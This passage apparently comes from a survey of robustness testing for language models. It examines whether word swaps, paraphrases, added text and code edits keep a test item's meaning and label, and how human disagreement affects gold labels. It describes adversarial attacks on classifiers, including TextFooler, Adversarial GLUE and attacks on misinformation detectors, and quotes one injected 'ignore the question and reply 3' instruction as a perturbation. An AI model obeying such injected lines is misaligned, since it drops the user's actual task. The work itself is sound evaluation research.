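Sentence encoders were no better at detecting a change of meaning. When Chiang and Lee replaced between one and ten words with antonyms, the similarity to the original sentence fell about as slowly as it did with synonyms. Even with random common words, it stayed at roughly 0.80 or more, and many attacks set the minimum similarity at 0.85 or lower. Two sentences that share most of their words get similar encodings, even if the remaining words change the meaning.

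The last filter was LanguageTool, a grammar checker. Chiang and Lee took 1,039 news items in which it found no errors and changed an average of 4.37 verbs per item to a wrong form. LanguageTool then reported 0.97 errors per item.

Stricter thresholds can replace one kind of bad edit with another. Morris and colleagues built a version of TextFooler with much higher similarity requirements and an extra check by the grammar checker LanguageTool. Chiang and Lee found that this version mostly replaced words with other forms of the same word, such as changing "world oil market" to "world oil marketed". The word-similarity filter favors such swaps, and LanguageTool misses many of them.

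Some programs still replace words without considering the context. The program in *Detect Before You Disambiguate* (2026), a study of how to detect ambiguous questions, takes synonyms from the first sense that WordNet lists, whatever the sentence. It turns "Who won the game?" into "Who prevailed the game?", but "prevailed" cannot take an object, even though it has the right sense. The 2024 toolkit in *Robustness of Large Language Models to Perturbations in Text* has a function that inserts either synonyms or antonyms. Tran's catalogue chooses synonyms by their sense in context, as Chiang and Lee recommend. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) uses a language model, Llama 3.3, with instructions to keep the meaning and the technical terms and to return a list of every swap, which makes the result much easier to check.

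### Paraphrase by a language model

A paraphrasing model takes a whole text and an instruction, and can change any word in the text. Because it uses the context, it seldom produces awkward phrases like "I highly urge it". When Romanou and colleagues had people rate GPT-4o's paraphrases, about 98% of the ratings were 4 or 5 out of 5.

The remaining mistakes are harder to notice because the text is fluent. If "Which of these animals is not a mammal?" becomes "Which of these animals belongs to the mammals?", the new question is good English, but the old answer is wrong. The instruction given to the paraphrasing model can make such mistakes more likely. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) asks for paraphrases "preserving the original meaning and avoiding negations", presumably to keep the model from adding confusing ones. If a question already contains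 "not", the model has to express the exception another way, such as "other than a mammal", or break one of the two rules.

In mathematics, a program can partly check whether a reworded text keeps its meaning. *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4* (2026) tests models that translate written proofs into Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. The researchers used a program to compare 2,976 reworded inputs with their originals. Every number and symbol was kept in 96.4% of them, and the rest differed only in formatting, such as numbers written as words. The program would not detect a change from "at least" to "at most", because neither phrase contains a number or symbol, so the researchers also read 100 pairs. They found that the meaning was the same in all of them.

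Even a faithful paraphrase can make a question easier. Romanou and colleagues found that paraphrasing did little harm to most models. They suggest that the paraphrasing model may standardize the language, or that models may do better on model-written text. In *MMAU-Pro* (2025), a benchmark of questions about audio recordings, one language model reworded the questions and a second reworded them again. Phi4-MM-Instruct's score rose from 37.5% to 40.2% and then 41.3%, and Qwen2.5-Omni-3B's from 43.4% to 48.2% and then 48.6%. The recordings did not change, so the gain came from the wording. *MMAU-Pro* attributes the gain to cues in the new wording that pointed to the right answer without any need to listen. Clearer questions could have had the same effect, and the scores do not show which explanation is right.

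Altering a test text can make it easier or harder even when its meaning and correct answer stay the same. The test then no longer compares a model's performance on two equally hard questions. If the paraphrase is easier than the original, a model that is sensitive to wording may show no drop in performance.

Paraphrasing a question can change a model's answer from right to wrong or from wrong to right. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) reports that two small models, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, lost 6 to 10 points of accuracy on reworded school science questions, although some of their wrong answers became right. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) also found many questions that models got wrong in the original wording but right in a paraphrase.

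### Adding irrelevant material

Some testers leave the original text intact and add a sentence, a story or an instruction, as Jia and Liang did with their sentence about Jeff Dean. The usual mistake is to add something that is relevant to the answer. For example, the answer to "Sara has 12 apples and gives 5 away. How many does she have left?" is 7. If a tester adds "Her brother ate 2 apples at lunch", the answer is still 7 if the brother ate his own apples, but 5 if he ate Sara's.

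*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) requires altered problems to keep their original numbers and gold answer, and has a language model confirm that the added text is irrelevant or unnecessary. It also adds instructions that contradict the task, and still expects the original answer. That expectation depends as much on a choice about whom the model should obey as on the problem itself. If a user's message ends with "ignore the question and reply 3", a reply of 3 is arguably what the user asked for.

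Whether added text changes a question's meaning can also be checked statistically. *Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026) tested 26 models on statistics questions from a school-level benchmark, collecting 30 answers to each question with added context and 30 without it. The number of correct answers did not shift overall, though it should have if the additions had given answers away or contradicted the questions. But additions that helped on some questions could have cancelled out others that misled, and the paper accepts that the result does not prove each addition neutral. A fall in accuracy would also have been hard to interpret, since even irrelevant text can distract models.

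### Changing format and spacing

Programs that alter the formatting of test texts add line breaks, double the spaces, turn numbered lists into bullet points, or put quotation marks around the whole text. These changes usually preserve the meaning because the words stay the same, but they cause problems when the formatting carries information. If numbered steps become bullet points, the question "Is the mistake in step 2 or step 3?" is harder to answer, and a single added space turns "nowhere" into "now here".

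Romanou and colleagues found rare failures among their own alterations, caused by small edits to important words. Some edits split the phrase "greater than", which can break the logical relation in a question. Others deleted "of" or "to" between two quantities.

Splitting words hurt performance far more on HumanEval, a benchmark in which models write short programs. Models copied the splits into their answers, which Romanou and colleagues attribute to mimicry. They wrote lines such as "return numbe r - i nt(numbe r)", which cannot run even though the intended calculation is clear. But HumanEval's prompts include the beginning of the program the model must continue, so some splits may have broken the code in the prompt.

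### A catalogue with measured rates

Tran's catalogue, *perturber*, groups 68 changes into 11 families, which cover all the methods above. Researchers tend to write their own programs for "typos" or "synonyms", so results under the same name may come from different edits. The catalogue is meant to give everyone the same edits. Tran also measured how often each family kept the meaning by having Llama 3.3 judge 313 pairs of original and altered texts, three times each.

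Changes to formatting, padding at the start or end of a text, and swaps between equivalent conventions, such as curly for straight quotation marks, all scored 1.00. Word-level changes, including typing errors and synonyms, scored 0.74. All the changes that a real user might plausibly make averaged 0.67, compared with 0.15 for a set of changes meant to alter the content. The judge's scores therefore separate the two groups. The exercise also exposed two faults in the catalogue's own programs.

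The individual rates are less reliable. All the pairs came from six short source texts, which can include few cases where layout matters. The judge also made mistakes. It accepted a rewording of "What is the capital of France" that begins "Why did the capital of France", although a question with that opening asks for a reason, not the name of a city. It also often rejected character changes after which, according to Tran, a reader can still recover the meaning. A rate of 0.74 may therefore leave out some edits that kept the meaning and include some that changed it.

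### Altered programs

With computer programs, "the same meaning" has an exact definition. *CodeMorph* (2025) calls a change from program P to program P′ semantics-preserving if the two behave alike on every input x:

$$P'(x) = P(x) \quad \text{for all } x$$

When the test text is a program, a tester can also run the original and altered versions and compare their outputs. *LLMs are Brittle to Simple Code Transformations* (2025) runs each altered program on all the original problem's test cases and discards it if it fails any. This catches many errors, but the tests can miss an input on which the two programs differ.

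Without such a check, edits to programs are easy to get wrong. Liu, Foundjem and colleagues (2025) warn in *Adversarial Attack Classification and Robustness Testing for Large Language Models for Code* that changed indentation or inconsistent renaming can break a program. If a tester renames the variable "total" in one line but not in the next, the program may crash.

Hort, Vidziunas and Moonen (2025), in *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators*, found that published methods often fail in this way. They applied 39 supposedly semantics-preserving changes, taken from the shared code of four earlier publications, to real C and C++ functions and inspected up to 20 results for each. They rejected a method if they found even one error, and 23 of the 39 (59%) changed what the code does. That is the share of methods that failed, not the share of altered programs that were wrong,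 but it means most of the methods could not be trusted to keep a label without further checks.

Hort and colleagues removed every method they caught changing a program's behavior, but the 16 that remained still changed the answers of two models for detecting security flaws, VulBERTa and PLBART, in 49% of cases. Both models were weak, with about 64% accuracy on data where always answering "no flaw" would score about 54%.

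## How researchers check that meaning and label survived

To check whether an edit kept a text's meaning and label, researchers ask people, compare embeddings, test whether each version follows from the other, or ask a language model. They can't run a text and compare its output with the original's, as a tester can with an altered program.

### Asking people about the meaning

When people see both versions of a text, their answers depend heavily on the wording of the question. Morris and colleagues found that earlier studies often asked how "similar" two passages were. Amazon's crowdsourcing platform offers a form for this, with answers from "Not Similar At All" to "Highly Similar". People tend to call passages similar if they share most of their words. In one review, TextFooler changed "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". Someone could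 reasonably call the two sentences "fairly similar" because the rest of the wording stayed the same, but hardly anyone would say that they mean the same thing.

Morris and colleagues asked people how strongly they agreed that the changes preserved the original meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and required an average of at least 4. For each combination of attack and dataset, they took 100 altered reviews that had fooled a classifier and collected ten answers per review. TextFooler's edits averaged 3.28, and edits from Alzantot and colleagues' genetic search averaged 2.70. On average, only about five of the ten judges chose the most common answer, so an average of 4 can include several people who thought the meaning had changed.

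Morris and colleagues then used human ratings to set the filters for their stricter version of TextFooler. They required a similarity of at least 0.9 for swapped words and 0.98 for whole passages. The average ratings on three review datasets rose to 4.06, 3.94 and 4.18. Across five datasets, the attack's success rate fell by 71 to 88 percentage points, from at least 85% to at most 15%. The word filter accounted for most of the drop. On Yelp reviews, the stricter attack succeeded 5.3% of the time, compared with 74.6% when the word filter was removed and 22.9% when the passage filter was removed.

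Strict filters also reject good edits, so the fall of more than 70 points does not mean that over 70% of the original edits were invalid. Chiang and Lee found that most of the surviving edits were trivial, such as "film" becoming "films". BERT's resistance to them is therefore weak evidence about how it handles real synonyms.

*Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* (Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues, 2026) misquotes another result from this study. It cites 38% as the share of edits that changed the meaning, but Morris and colleagues report that 38% of the altered texts introduced grammatical errors. A grammatical error doesn't always change the meaning. Morris and colleagues' own example, "Shall I compares thee to a summer's day?", is ungrammatical but means the same as Shakespeare's line.

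### Asking people for the label

If a test only reuses the old label, researchers can ask people to label the altered text without asking about its meaning. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) asked both questions in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, using reviews of up to 50 words that nine word-replacement programs had altered. Each of the 378 participants first judged whether five altered and five unaltered reviews, shown one at a time, were positive or negative. No participant saw two versions of the same review at this stage. Later, participants saw altered reviews next to the originals and rated whether the meaning had survived, from 1 ("no") to 4 ("yes").

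| Program | Participants chose the original label | Average rating for meaning (1–4) |
|---|---|---|
| IGA | 87.5% | 2.58 |
| Kuleshov | 86.8% | 2.09 |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 2.47 |
| FGA | 84.2% | 2.67 |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 2.09 |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 2.07 |
| PSO | 63.5% | 1.99 |
| BAE | 55.4% | 1.7 |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 1.7 |
| All programs | 71.9% | 2.11 |
| Unaltered reviews | 88.8% | |

BAE and CLARE let a language model propose words that fit the context, and people gave their output the original label only slightly more than half the time. Texts edited by the program Kuleshov kept their label almost as often as unedited texts, but their rating for meaning was close to 2, which stood for "somehow". A tester who requires only the same label would therefore accept much output that a tester who requires the same meaning would reject.

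Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that people would put 28% of the altered texts in a different class. But people also disagreed with the gold label on 11% of the unaltered reviews. One can correct for this roughly with the formula for measured accuracy given earlier. If people are right 88.8% of the time on both kinds of text, and a share v of the altered texts kept its label, then

$$0.888\,v + 0.112\,(1-v) = 0.719$$

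which gives v ≈ 0.78. About 22% of the altered reviews would then have changed their label. The estimate is rough because some reviews may have become too garbled to have a clear label.

Replacing more words lowered the ratings for meaning but had no detectable effect on whether people chose the original label. Limiting the number of changed words is therefore a poor way to preserve the label, since replacing only "great" with "awful" can change a review from positive to negative.

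*Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people could make better edits than programs. Forty-three crowdworkers replaced words in 170 film reviews while watching how each change affected a classifier. Their task was to fool the classifier but keep the meaning and the grammar. Four programs attacked the same reviews, and new judges rated the sentiment of every result from 1 to 5. An edit counted as preserving the sentiment if the average rating fell on the same side of 3 as the original label.

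| Who made the edits | Kept the sentiment, classifier fooled | Kept the sentiment, classifier not fooled |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 58% | 90% |
| Genetic search | 86% | 98% |
| TextFooler | 93% | 100% (one review) |
| BAE | 82% | 97% |
| SememePSO | 82% | none |

The crowdworkers fooled the classifier on about half of the reviews, but often by changing the review's sentiment. Under the same instructions, they kept the sentiment in 90% of the edits that did not fool it. This is the selection effect calculated earlier. Because the classifier was about 94% accurate, many of the edits that changed its answer had also changed the correct answer. The percentages exclude 80 texts with an average rating of exactly 3, which had no clear sentiment.

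BAE kept the sentiment in 82% of its successful attacks in Mozes and colleagues' study, but participants in Dyrmishi and colleagues' study gave the original label to only 55% of its output. Text length may explain part of the difference, because Mozes and colleagues used complete film reviews, in which one changed word matters less. In one review, TextFooler changed "one of the dullest movies" to "one of the neatest movies", and the judges still gave the review the most negative rating possible, presumably because the rest was so critical.

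### Why *Adversarial GLUE* kept only a tenth of its examples

The lowest figure for validity comes from *Adversarial GLUE*. Wang and colleagues applied a range of attacks to five language tasks, and five annotators labeled each candidate that reached them. Wang and colleagues kept a candidate only if at least four annotators agreed on a label and that label matched the original. They report that only around 10% of the generated examples met these requirements, and that the rest either changed the meaning or misled the annotators.

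However, two automatic filters removed most of the rejected examples before the annotators saw them. One kept an attack only if it fooled two other models besides the one it was designed to fool. The other removed texts in which more than 15% of the words had changed. For attacks on single words, the filters rejected 77% to 85% of the successful attacks, depending on the task. Out of every 100 successful attacks on sentiment classifiers, the filters removed about 78, the annotators rejected 12, and 10 remained.

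The table shows the breakdown by method for sentiment and the share that the annotators accepted on MNLI. In MNLI, a model decides whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. The acceptance rates are calculated from the published figures for each stage.

| Method | Rejected by automatic filters, sentiment | Rejected by annotators, sentiment | Kept, sentiment | Accepted of those annotators saw, sentiment | Accepted of those annotators saw, MNLI |
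|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextBugger (misspellings) | 87% | 3% | 10% | 78% | 65% |
| CompAttack (mixed edits) | 74% | 13% | 13% | 50% | 17% |
| BERT-Attack (words proposed by BERT) | 79% | 11% | 10% | 48% | 20% |
| TextFooler (nearby words in an embedding) | 75% | 16% | 9% | 37% | 22% |
| SememePSO (words from a knowledge base) | 74% | 17% | 9% | 35% | 23% |

The five methods kept similar shares of their examples, but annotators accepted a clearly larger share of the misspellings than of the other changes, which makes sense because readers can usually repair misspellings. Two of the three methods that altered whole sentences also ended with about 10% of their sentiment examples. The third ended with 40%, but it succeeded on fewer than 1% of attempted texts.

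Even the acceptance rates don't show how often the programs produce valid texts. The first filter probably favored invalid ones. An edit that really turns a positive review negative should change all three models' answers, whereas a valid edit changes all three only if it exploits a weakness they share. The limit on changed words may have favored valid texts, although Dyrmishi and colleagues' results suggest that it did little to preserve the label.

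The annotators also made mistakes on unaltered texts, individually labeling 89.2% of sentiment examples and 80.4% of MNLI examples correctly. If their mistakes were independent, at least four of five would choose the correct label for about 91% of the sentiment examples and 75% of the MNLI examples. By this rough estimate, the rule would reject a quarter of MNLI examples even if no one had altered them. The strict rule suits a benchmark because it yields reliable labels, but the resulting rejection rate exaggerates the damage that the attacks did.

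### Similarity scores

Human annotation is slow, so most programs filter their edits automatically. The usual filter compares the two lists of numbers that a sentence encoder produces, u and v, by the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

Identical lists score 1, and the tester rejects pairs below a threshold such as the 0.98 that Morris and colleagues chose.

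Alkaeed and colleagues point out that "patient has chest pain" and "patient denies chest pain" can score as similar although they have opposite meanings. A crude encoding that records only which words occur shows why. The sentences have four words each and share three, so they score 3/4 = 0.75. "Patient reports thoracic discomfort" is much closer in meaning to "patient has chest pain", but they share only one word and score 0.25. A reversed meaning also scores higher in a longer text. Changing only "has" to "denies" in a note of 50 different words gives 49/50 = 0.98.

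Modern encoders recognize synonyms and don't just count shared words. But "has" and "denies" both occur before symptoms in medical notes, so their embeddings can be similar, and a single verb has little effect on the encoding of a long passage. Chiang and Lee found a similar problem when they replaced words with antonyms.

An encoder can do well on a standard test and still fail in this way. Morris and colleagues report that the encoder in TextFooler had a correlation of 0.78 with human similarity ratings on such a test, and that a version of BERT trained for the purpose reached 0.87. An encoder can do well by separating related sentences from unrelated ones, but an attack produces nearly identical pairs, and the filter has to find the one difference that matters. Even 0.98 is not a general standard, because it came from one encoder and one set of human ratings.

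*OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024* (Lewoniewski, Stolarski and colleagues, 2024) reports a case in which automatic scoring failed to detect changes in meaning. The team competed to alter texts so that misinformation classifiers changed their answers. The organizers' program multiplied three measures: whether the classifier's answer changed, how similar the meaning was, and how many characters stayed the same. It measured meaning with BLEURT, a model that scores the similarity of two texts. The team's entries had average BLEURT scores from 0.68 to 0.86, but people who read the altered texts judged that only 11% of them preserved the meaning.

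One figure is an average degree of similarity and the other is a share of texts, so a score of 0.8 does not mean that 80% of the texts were valid. Still, a reader would hardly expect such scores from a collection in which nine out of ten texts had changed their meaning or made no sense.

Lewoniewski and colleagues give two explanations: BLEURT may be less sensitive than human readers, and the program split long texts into sentences and averaged their scores. If five sentences stay the same and score 1, while a sixth is reversed and scores 0.2, the average is still 0.87. The team's texts had six sentences on average, and human checkers judged each text as a whole.

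When the team examined a selection of single edits, about half introduced false information, such as changing "Teck was a professional athlete" to "Teck was a professional maid". About a quarter reversed a statement, such as changing "Grease did not have a soundtrack" to "Grease did include a soundtrack". Only about 15% fully kept the meaning. The team argues that most of a long text's meaning survived anyway. This is a fair point for judging the bias of a news article, but in fact-checking, a single reversed sentence can determine the answer.

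The team chose and tuned its methods to raise the combined score, which included BLEURT, and this may also help explain the gap. Tuning this way favors edits that BLEURT overrates, so the score becomes less reliable as a check on them.

### Entailment in both directions

One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. "The patient has severe chest pain" entails "the patient has chest pain", but not the reverse, because the second sentence leaves out how bad the pain is. Two texts have the same factual meaning if each entails the other. Checking only whether the original entails the altered text would miss omissions, and checking only the reverse would miss additions.

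Alkaeed and colleagues used this principle to check reworded medical exam questions. They took 200 multiple-choice questions and had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the text of each in ten ways, leaving the answer options unchanged. These included expanding abbreviations, replacing clinical terms with everyday ones, reordering the text, and rephrasing the question. They told the model not to change any clinical fact, including numbers, negation, timing and dosage.

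Three models then estimated the probabilities that one version entailed the other, contradicted it, or did neither. With p as the original, p′ as the rewording and e as the probability of entailment, a model accepted the pair if

$$e(p\to p')\ge 0.85 \quad\text{and}\quad e(p'\to p)\ge 0.85$$

and the probability of contradiction was low in both directions. A rewording passed if at least two of the three models accepted it, and 1,776 out of 2,000 did.

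This check suits the chest-pain example, because "has" and "denies" contradict each other no matter how many words the sentences share. But the models that judge entailment can be fragile themselves. One of the three was a version of RoBERTa-large trained on MNLI. Wang and colleagues tested another RoBERTa-large, which scored about 90% on ordinary MNLI examples but only 51% and 40% on the two parts of the *Adversarial GLUE* version. They had selected the adversarial examples to fool models of this kind, so the lower scores are close to a worst case. In one example, adding "and true is true" to a sentence changed the verdict from entailment to contradiction. Requiring two of three models to agree helps only if they don't make the same mistake.

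Entailment is also a relation between statements, but an exam question includes a request, such as "What is the most likely diagnosis?", which is neither true nor false. If a rewording kept every fact about the patient but changed the request to "What is the best next test?", an entailment model that relies mainly on the facts might accept it.

The clinician who reviewed the results saw only the 1,776 rewordings that had passed the entailment check, so the study doesn't show how many of the 224 rejected ones were acceptable, or how much worse the set would have been without the check. If the check tends to reject rewordings that depart further from the original, those that remain are also an easier test than the varied ways people ask questions.

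### Language models as judges

Researchers can give a language model the original and altered texts and ask it to answer yes or no on whether the meaning is preserved. Alkaeed and colleagues gave this task to GPT-5.2 and MedLLaMA3, a medical model. Their instruction listed what had to stay the same: the diagnosis, medication, symptoms, recorded findings and overall clinical context, including severity, timing and negation. This check has no numerical threshold, and its strictness depends on the instruction.

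The judges rejected 23 of the 1,776 rewordings. A licensed clinician who could not see the judges' answers reviewed all 1,776 over three weeks and rejected 15. The clinician then re-examined the judges' 23 rejections, restored eight and confirmed 15, which left 1,761 rewordings. The final counts imply that the clinician rejected nothing that the judges had accepted.

The agreement is nearly perfect largely because the clinician accepted almost every rewording. A judge that always answered "yes" would have agreed with the clinician in 1,761 of 1,776 cases (99.2%), compared with 1,768 (99.5%) for the actual judges. The judges' rejections are more informative, and the clinician overruled about a third of them. To find out how many bad rewordings a judge misses, researchers could plant some, for instance by deleting a "not" or changing "left" to "right", and count how many the judge finds.

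The judges were also not independent of the rest of the procedure. OpenAI developed both the judge GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o-mini, which wrote the rewordings. Models from one developer may share training data and habits, so GPT-5.2 may accept the same harmful phrases that GPT-4o-mini tends to produce. The instructions to GPT-4o-mini and to the judges listed much the same facts, so changes to anything else may go undetected. Alkaeed and colleagues also used the judges to set the entailment threshold. They tried values from 0.70 to 0.90 and chose 0.85, around which the number of accepted rewordings levelled off. The later agreement between the two checks is therefore partly a result of how the threshold was set.

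The clinician provides an outside check, but a single reviewer can have blind spots that nobody measures. Two clinicians might disagree about whether "heart attack" is as specific as the original term, or whether "chest discomfort" is milder than "chest pain". Reviewing 1,776 pairs in three weeks means about 85 a day with no days off. Someone who has just read the original may also read its meaning into an ambiguous rewording. The clinician judged whether the meaning had survived, which differs slightly from answering the reworded question afresh and checking the answer against the gold label.

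### What the accepted rewordings revealed

Alkaeed and colleagues gave the accepted rewordings to 16 small open models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. On average, between 7% and 17% of the rewordings changed a model's answer, depending on the model and the dataset. The share of questions that a model answered correctly in at least one wording and incorrectly in another ranged from 15% to 37%. Medical training did not consistently make models more stable.

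The lowest figure, 15%, was for Qwen2.5-1.5B on the harder dataset, where it answered only 29% of the original questions correctly. Like Model B in the earlier example, it was stable partly because it often gave wrong answers to every wording of a question.

Some of the instability came from compressing each model's weights to four bits, which the researchers did to save memory. They repeated the tests on eight of the larger models without compression. For Llama 3.1 8B on the easier dataset, the share of questions the model answered sometimes correctly and sometimes incorrectly fell from 20% to 12%. The effect was usually smaller than this, and in two of the sixteen comparisons the uncompressed model was less stable.

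Rephrasing the question was consistently among the most disruptive changes, and using everyday language was also disruptive, especially on the harder dataset. Expanding abbreviations and switching between active and passive sentences generally did less harm. The disruptive changes are also the ones where a small shift in meaning is easiest to miss.

A few missed errors could affect the share of unstable questions much more than the average share of changed answers. Each question had about 8.8 accepted rewordings. If 1% of them had really changed the correct answer, and these were scattered at random, about 8% of the questions would include at least one. At 3%, about 24% would. A single bad rewording can make a question count as unstable, so the figures of 15% to 37% depend heavily on how thorough the checks were. For the average share of changed answers, even a 3% rate of bad rewordings could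 account for at most 3 of the 7 to 17 percentage points.

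## Texts on which people disagree, and wording that carries information

A carried-over label can be right or wrong only if the original text has one correct label, and many texts don't. One item in SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs based on image captions, describes a person gliding with a huge parachute at sunrise. The task is to decide whether it follows that "the person is falling to safety with the parachute". Three of the five original annotators thought so, and "entailment" became the gold label. Nie, Zhou and Bansal asked 100 people the same question for *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (2020). Fifty said it followed, and fifty said it might or might not be true. If a tester alters this pair and keeps the label "entailment", the label reflects how only half of those people read the original.

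### Why the disagreement is not just carelessness

In *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) tested whether annotators' votes split simply because some annotators weren't paying attention. They took 100 sentence pairs from each of five datasets and showed each pair to 50 people, who used a slider to rate how likely the second sentence was to be true if the first was. After removing raters whose answers were largely unrelated to anyone else's, they had 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each.

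Ratings of a pair should cluster around one point if the pair has one true answer and people miss it by random amounts, and around two points if people understand the sentences in two different ways. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski fitted a single bell curve to each pair's ratings, then a model that allowed several curves, and checked which better predicted ten ratings they had held back. A second cluster that arose by chance would not help predict new ratings. One curve was enough for most pairs, but 20% had a second cluster with more than a fifth of the weight. In one such pair, people disagreed about whether swatting something has to be forceful.

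Pavlick and Kwiatkowski found no sign that more context would settle the disagreements. They tested whether readers disagree about isolated sentences because each reader fills in the missing context differently. They collected ratings for pairs of words shown alone, in sentences, and with a whole paragraph. The variance of the ratings rose with more context, from 0.34 to 0.41 to 0.56. Inattention may explain part of the rise, since reading a paragraph takes more effort, and they call this experiment exploratory.

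Nie and colleagues built a larger collection, ChaosNLI, with 100 labels for each of 4,645 items. They screened annotators strictly. For the SNLI and MNLI items, about 40% of applicants failed an entry test of five easy questions. About one in ten later questions was a hidden check whose answer nearly everyone had agreed on, and the researchers blocked anyone who got fewer than 75% of these checks right. The remaining annotators averaged about 92%.

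The new majority often differed from the old label:

| Source | Items | Labels behind the old answer | Majority changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI, items with only three of five votes for the gold label | 1,514 | 5 | 25.0% |
| MNLI, items with only three of five votes for the gold label | 1,599 | 5 | 31.8% |
| αNLI (choose the likelier explanation of a story's ending) | 1,532 | 1 | 10.6% |

Nie and colleagues picked the SNLI and MNLI items because the original annotators had disagreed on them. The changed labels make up 3.8% of the complete SNLI development set and 5.1% of the MNLI one, each about 10,000 items, which is still enough to matter when a model is very accurate.

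Five votes are too few to settle a close question. If 60% of all readers hold one view, at least three of five randomly chosen annotators will hold the other view 32% of the time. Even 100 votes aren't always enough. When Nie and colleagues had a separate group of 100 people label 200 items from each source, the two groups' majorities agreed on 94% of the SNLI items but only 86% of the MNLI items. The majority label also changed on some questions that weren't close. Three of the five original annotators had inferred that a woman wearing headphones on a bench was listening to music, but 93 of the 100 new annotators said one couldn't tell.

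The accuracy of the models of the time fell from about 90% on the items where people agreed most to about 50% on those where they agreed least. A robustness test that includes items with low agreement will count many changed answers as failures, even though two people might also have disagreed on the answer.

### Keeping the spread, or choosing one label

*The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) argues that researchers should stop treating disagreement between annotators as noise. A majority vote gives a 51-to-49 split and a unanimous answer the same gold label, and developers then train and score models as if the two were equally certain. Plank uses "human label variation" for differences that remain when people give their best judgement, and reserves "error" for mistakes such as slips of attention. The main practical proposal is to publish every annotator's label along with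 the combined one.

Plank accepts a single label where people largely agree, such as on the capital of Italy or whether "learn" is a verb. Plank's argument is about questions such as whether a comment is toxic, or what someone means by answering "Everything ok?" with "I'm just mad at my agent". Variation in the answers to such questions is often hard to tell from error, which Plank regards as an open problem.

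Disagreement doesn't prove that several answers are right, however. *The Extraordinary Failure of Complement Coercion Crowdsourcing* (2020) describes an inference task on which annotators disagreed although usually only one label was correct, so keeping all their labels would keep wrong ones. The paper attributes the disagreement to people's difficulty in imagining a scenario other than the one that first came to mind.

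Stricter instructions could also remove some disagreement. When researchers first defined the inference task, Zaenen and colleagues wanted precise rules about how much knowledge of the world annotators could use. Manning replied that the task should feel natural to untrained people, because the aim was to model the inferences they really make. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski side with Manning. The better choice depends on the purpose of the test. The spread of people's interpretations is the right answer when a model has to predict how customers will take an announcement, but it is irrelevant when the model has to give the maximum dose of a drug.

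*Position* (2026) holds that every ground truth is a human construction. *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) argues for detecting ambiguity in inference items, and *SHALA-LLM* (2026) uses ChaosNLI in work on aligning language models with ambiguous labels.

### An edit that moves readers but not the majority

Suppose a film review contains the sentence "I enjoyed most of it", and a program changes "most" to "parts". Suppose also that, of 100 readers, 90 call the original review positive and 60 call the altered one positive. The label carried over from the original still matches the majority, so the test counts the edit as harmless, although at least 30 readers have changed their verdict.

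A check by a few new annotators would often miss the change too. If readers split 60 to 40, a majority of five annotators would choose "positive" 68% of the time. The four-of-five rule in *Adversarial GLUE* is more sensitive and would accept the altered review only 34% of the time. The rest of the time it would discard the review, so nobody would learn how a model handles it.

A test could compare the two spreads directly. Nie and colleagues use the Jensen–Shannon distance. For two spreads p and q over the same labels, with m as their average, it is

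$$d(p,q)=\sqrt{\tfrac12\sum_i p_i\log\frac{p_i}{m_i}+\tfrac12\sum_i q_i\log\frac{q_i}{m_i}}$$

The distance is zero if the spreads are identical and grows as they become more different. For the two reviews, m is 75% positive and 25% negative, and the distance is 0.25 with natural logarithms (0.30 with logarithms to base 2). The two groups who judged the same ChaosNLI items differed by 0.04 to 0.07 on average. The edit therefore changed readers' judgments much more than a change of annotators normally would.

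The same measure can show whether a model moved as readers did. Below are three invented models and the probability that each gives to "positive":

| | Original review | Altered review | Verdict of a test with the old label | Distance from readers on the altered review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readers | 90% | 60% | | |
| Model D | 90% | 90% | Pass | 0.25 |
| Model E | 90% | 60% | Pass | 0 |
| Model F | 90% | 45% | Fail | 0.11 |

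Model D passes the usual test and Model F fails it, but Model F's estimate is much closer to what readers thought. A user who needs a single verdict may still prefer Model D because it agrees with the majority, so the distance is useful alongside accuracy but is a poor replacement for it.

Such a test needs many annotators. With 100 for each version, a shift from 90% to 60% is far larger than chance would explain, but with ten it could easily be chance. The test also needs model percentages that reflect how people's answers are divided. On the MNLI part of ChaosNLI, every model that Nie and colleagues tested was further from the human spread than a baseline that gave all three labels equal probability. Those models dated from around 2019 and were trained with a single label for each example. A tester can ask a current chat model the same question many times and count its answers, but this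 measures how much one model's answers vary, which may not match how much people disagree.

### When style is part of the message

Readers also get information from features of a text that testers tend to treat as decoration. "Fine." and "Fine!" contain the same word, but the first can sound resentful. A complaint in capitals suggests anger. Hedging changes the claim itself, since "the tablets may be making me dizzy" commits the writer to less than "the tablets are making me dizzy".

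Whether a change in wording matters depends on the task. "Could you look at this when you have time?" and "Look at this now" are the same request with different urgency. A program that sends messages to the right department should treat them alike, but one that ranks messages by urgency should not. Names are usually interchangeable in an arithmetic problem, but elsewhere they can help readers identify who a pronoun refers to. In "Maria told Mark that she had won", most readers will take "she" to be Maria. If a program replaces "Mark" with "Anna", readers may disagree about who won.

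### Replacing group terms in toxicity detection

The clearest evidence that an apparently neutral swap can change the label comes from research on fairness. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Perot and colleagues, 2018) examines a model that estimates how likely an internet comment is to be toxic, which the paper defines as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make people leave a discussion. The model gave "Some people are gay" a score of 98% and "Some people are straight" a score of 2%. Neither statement is toxic, so the difference is a fault in the model.

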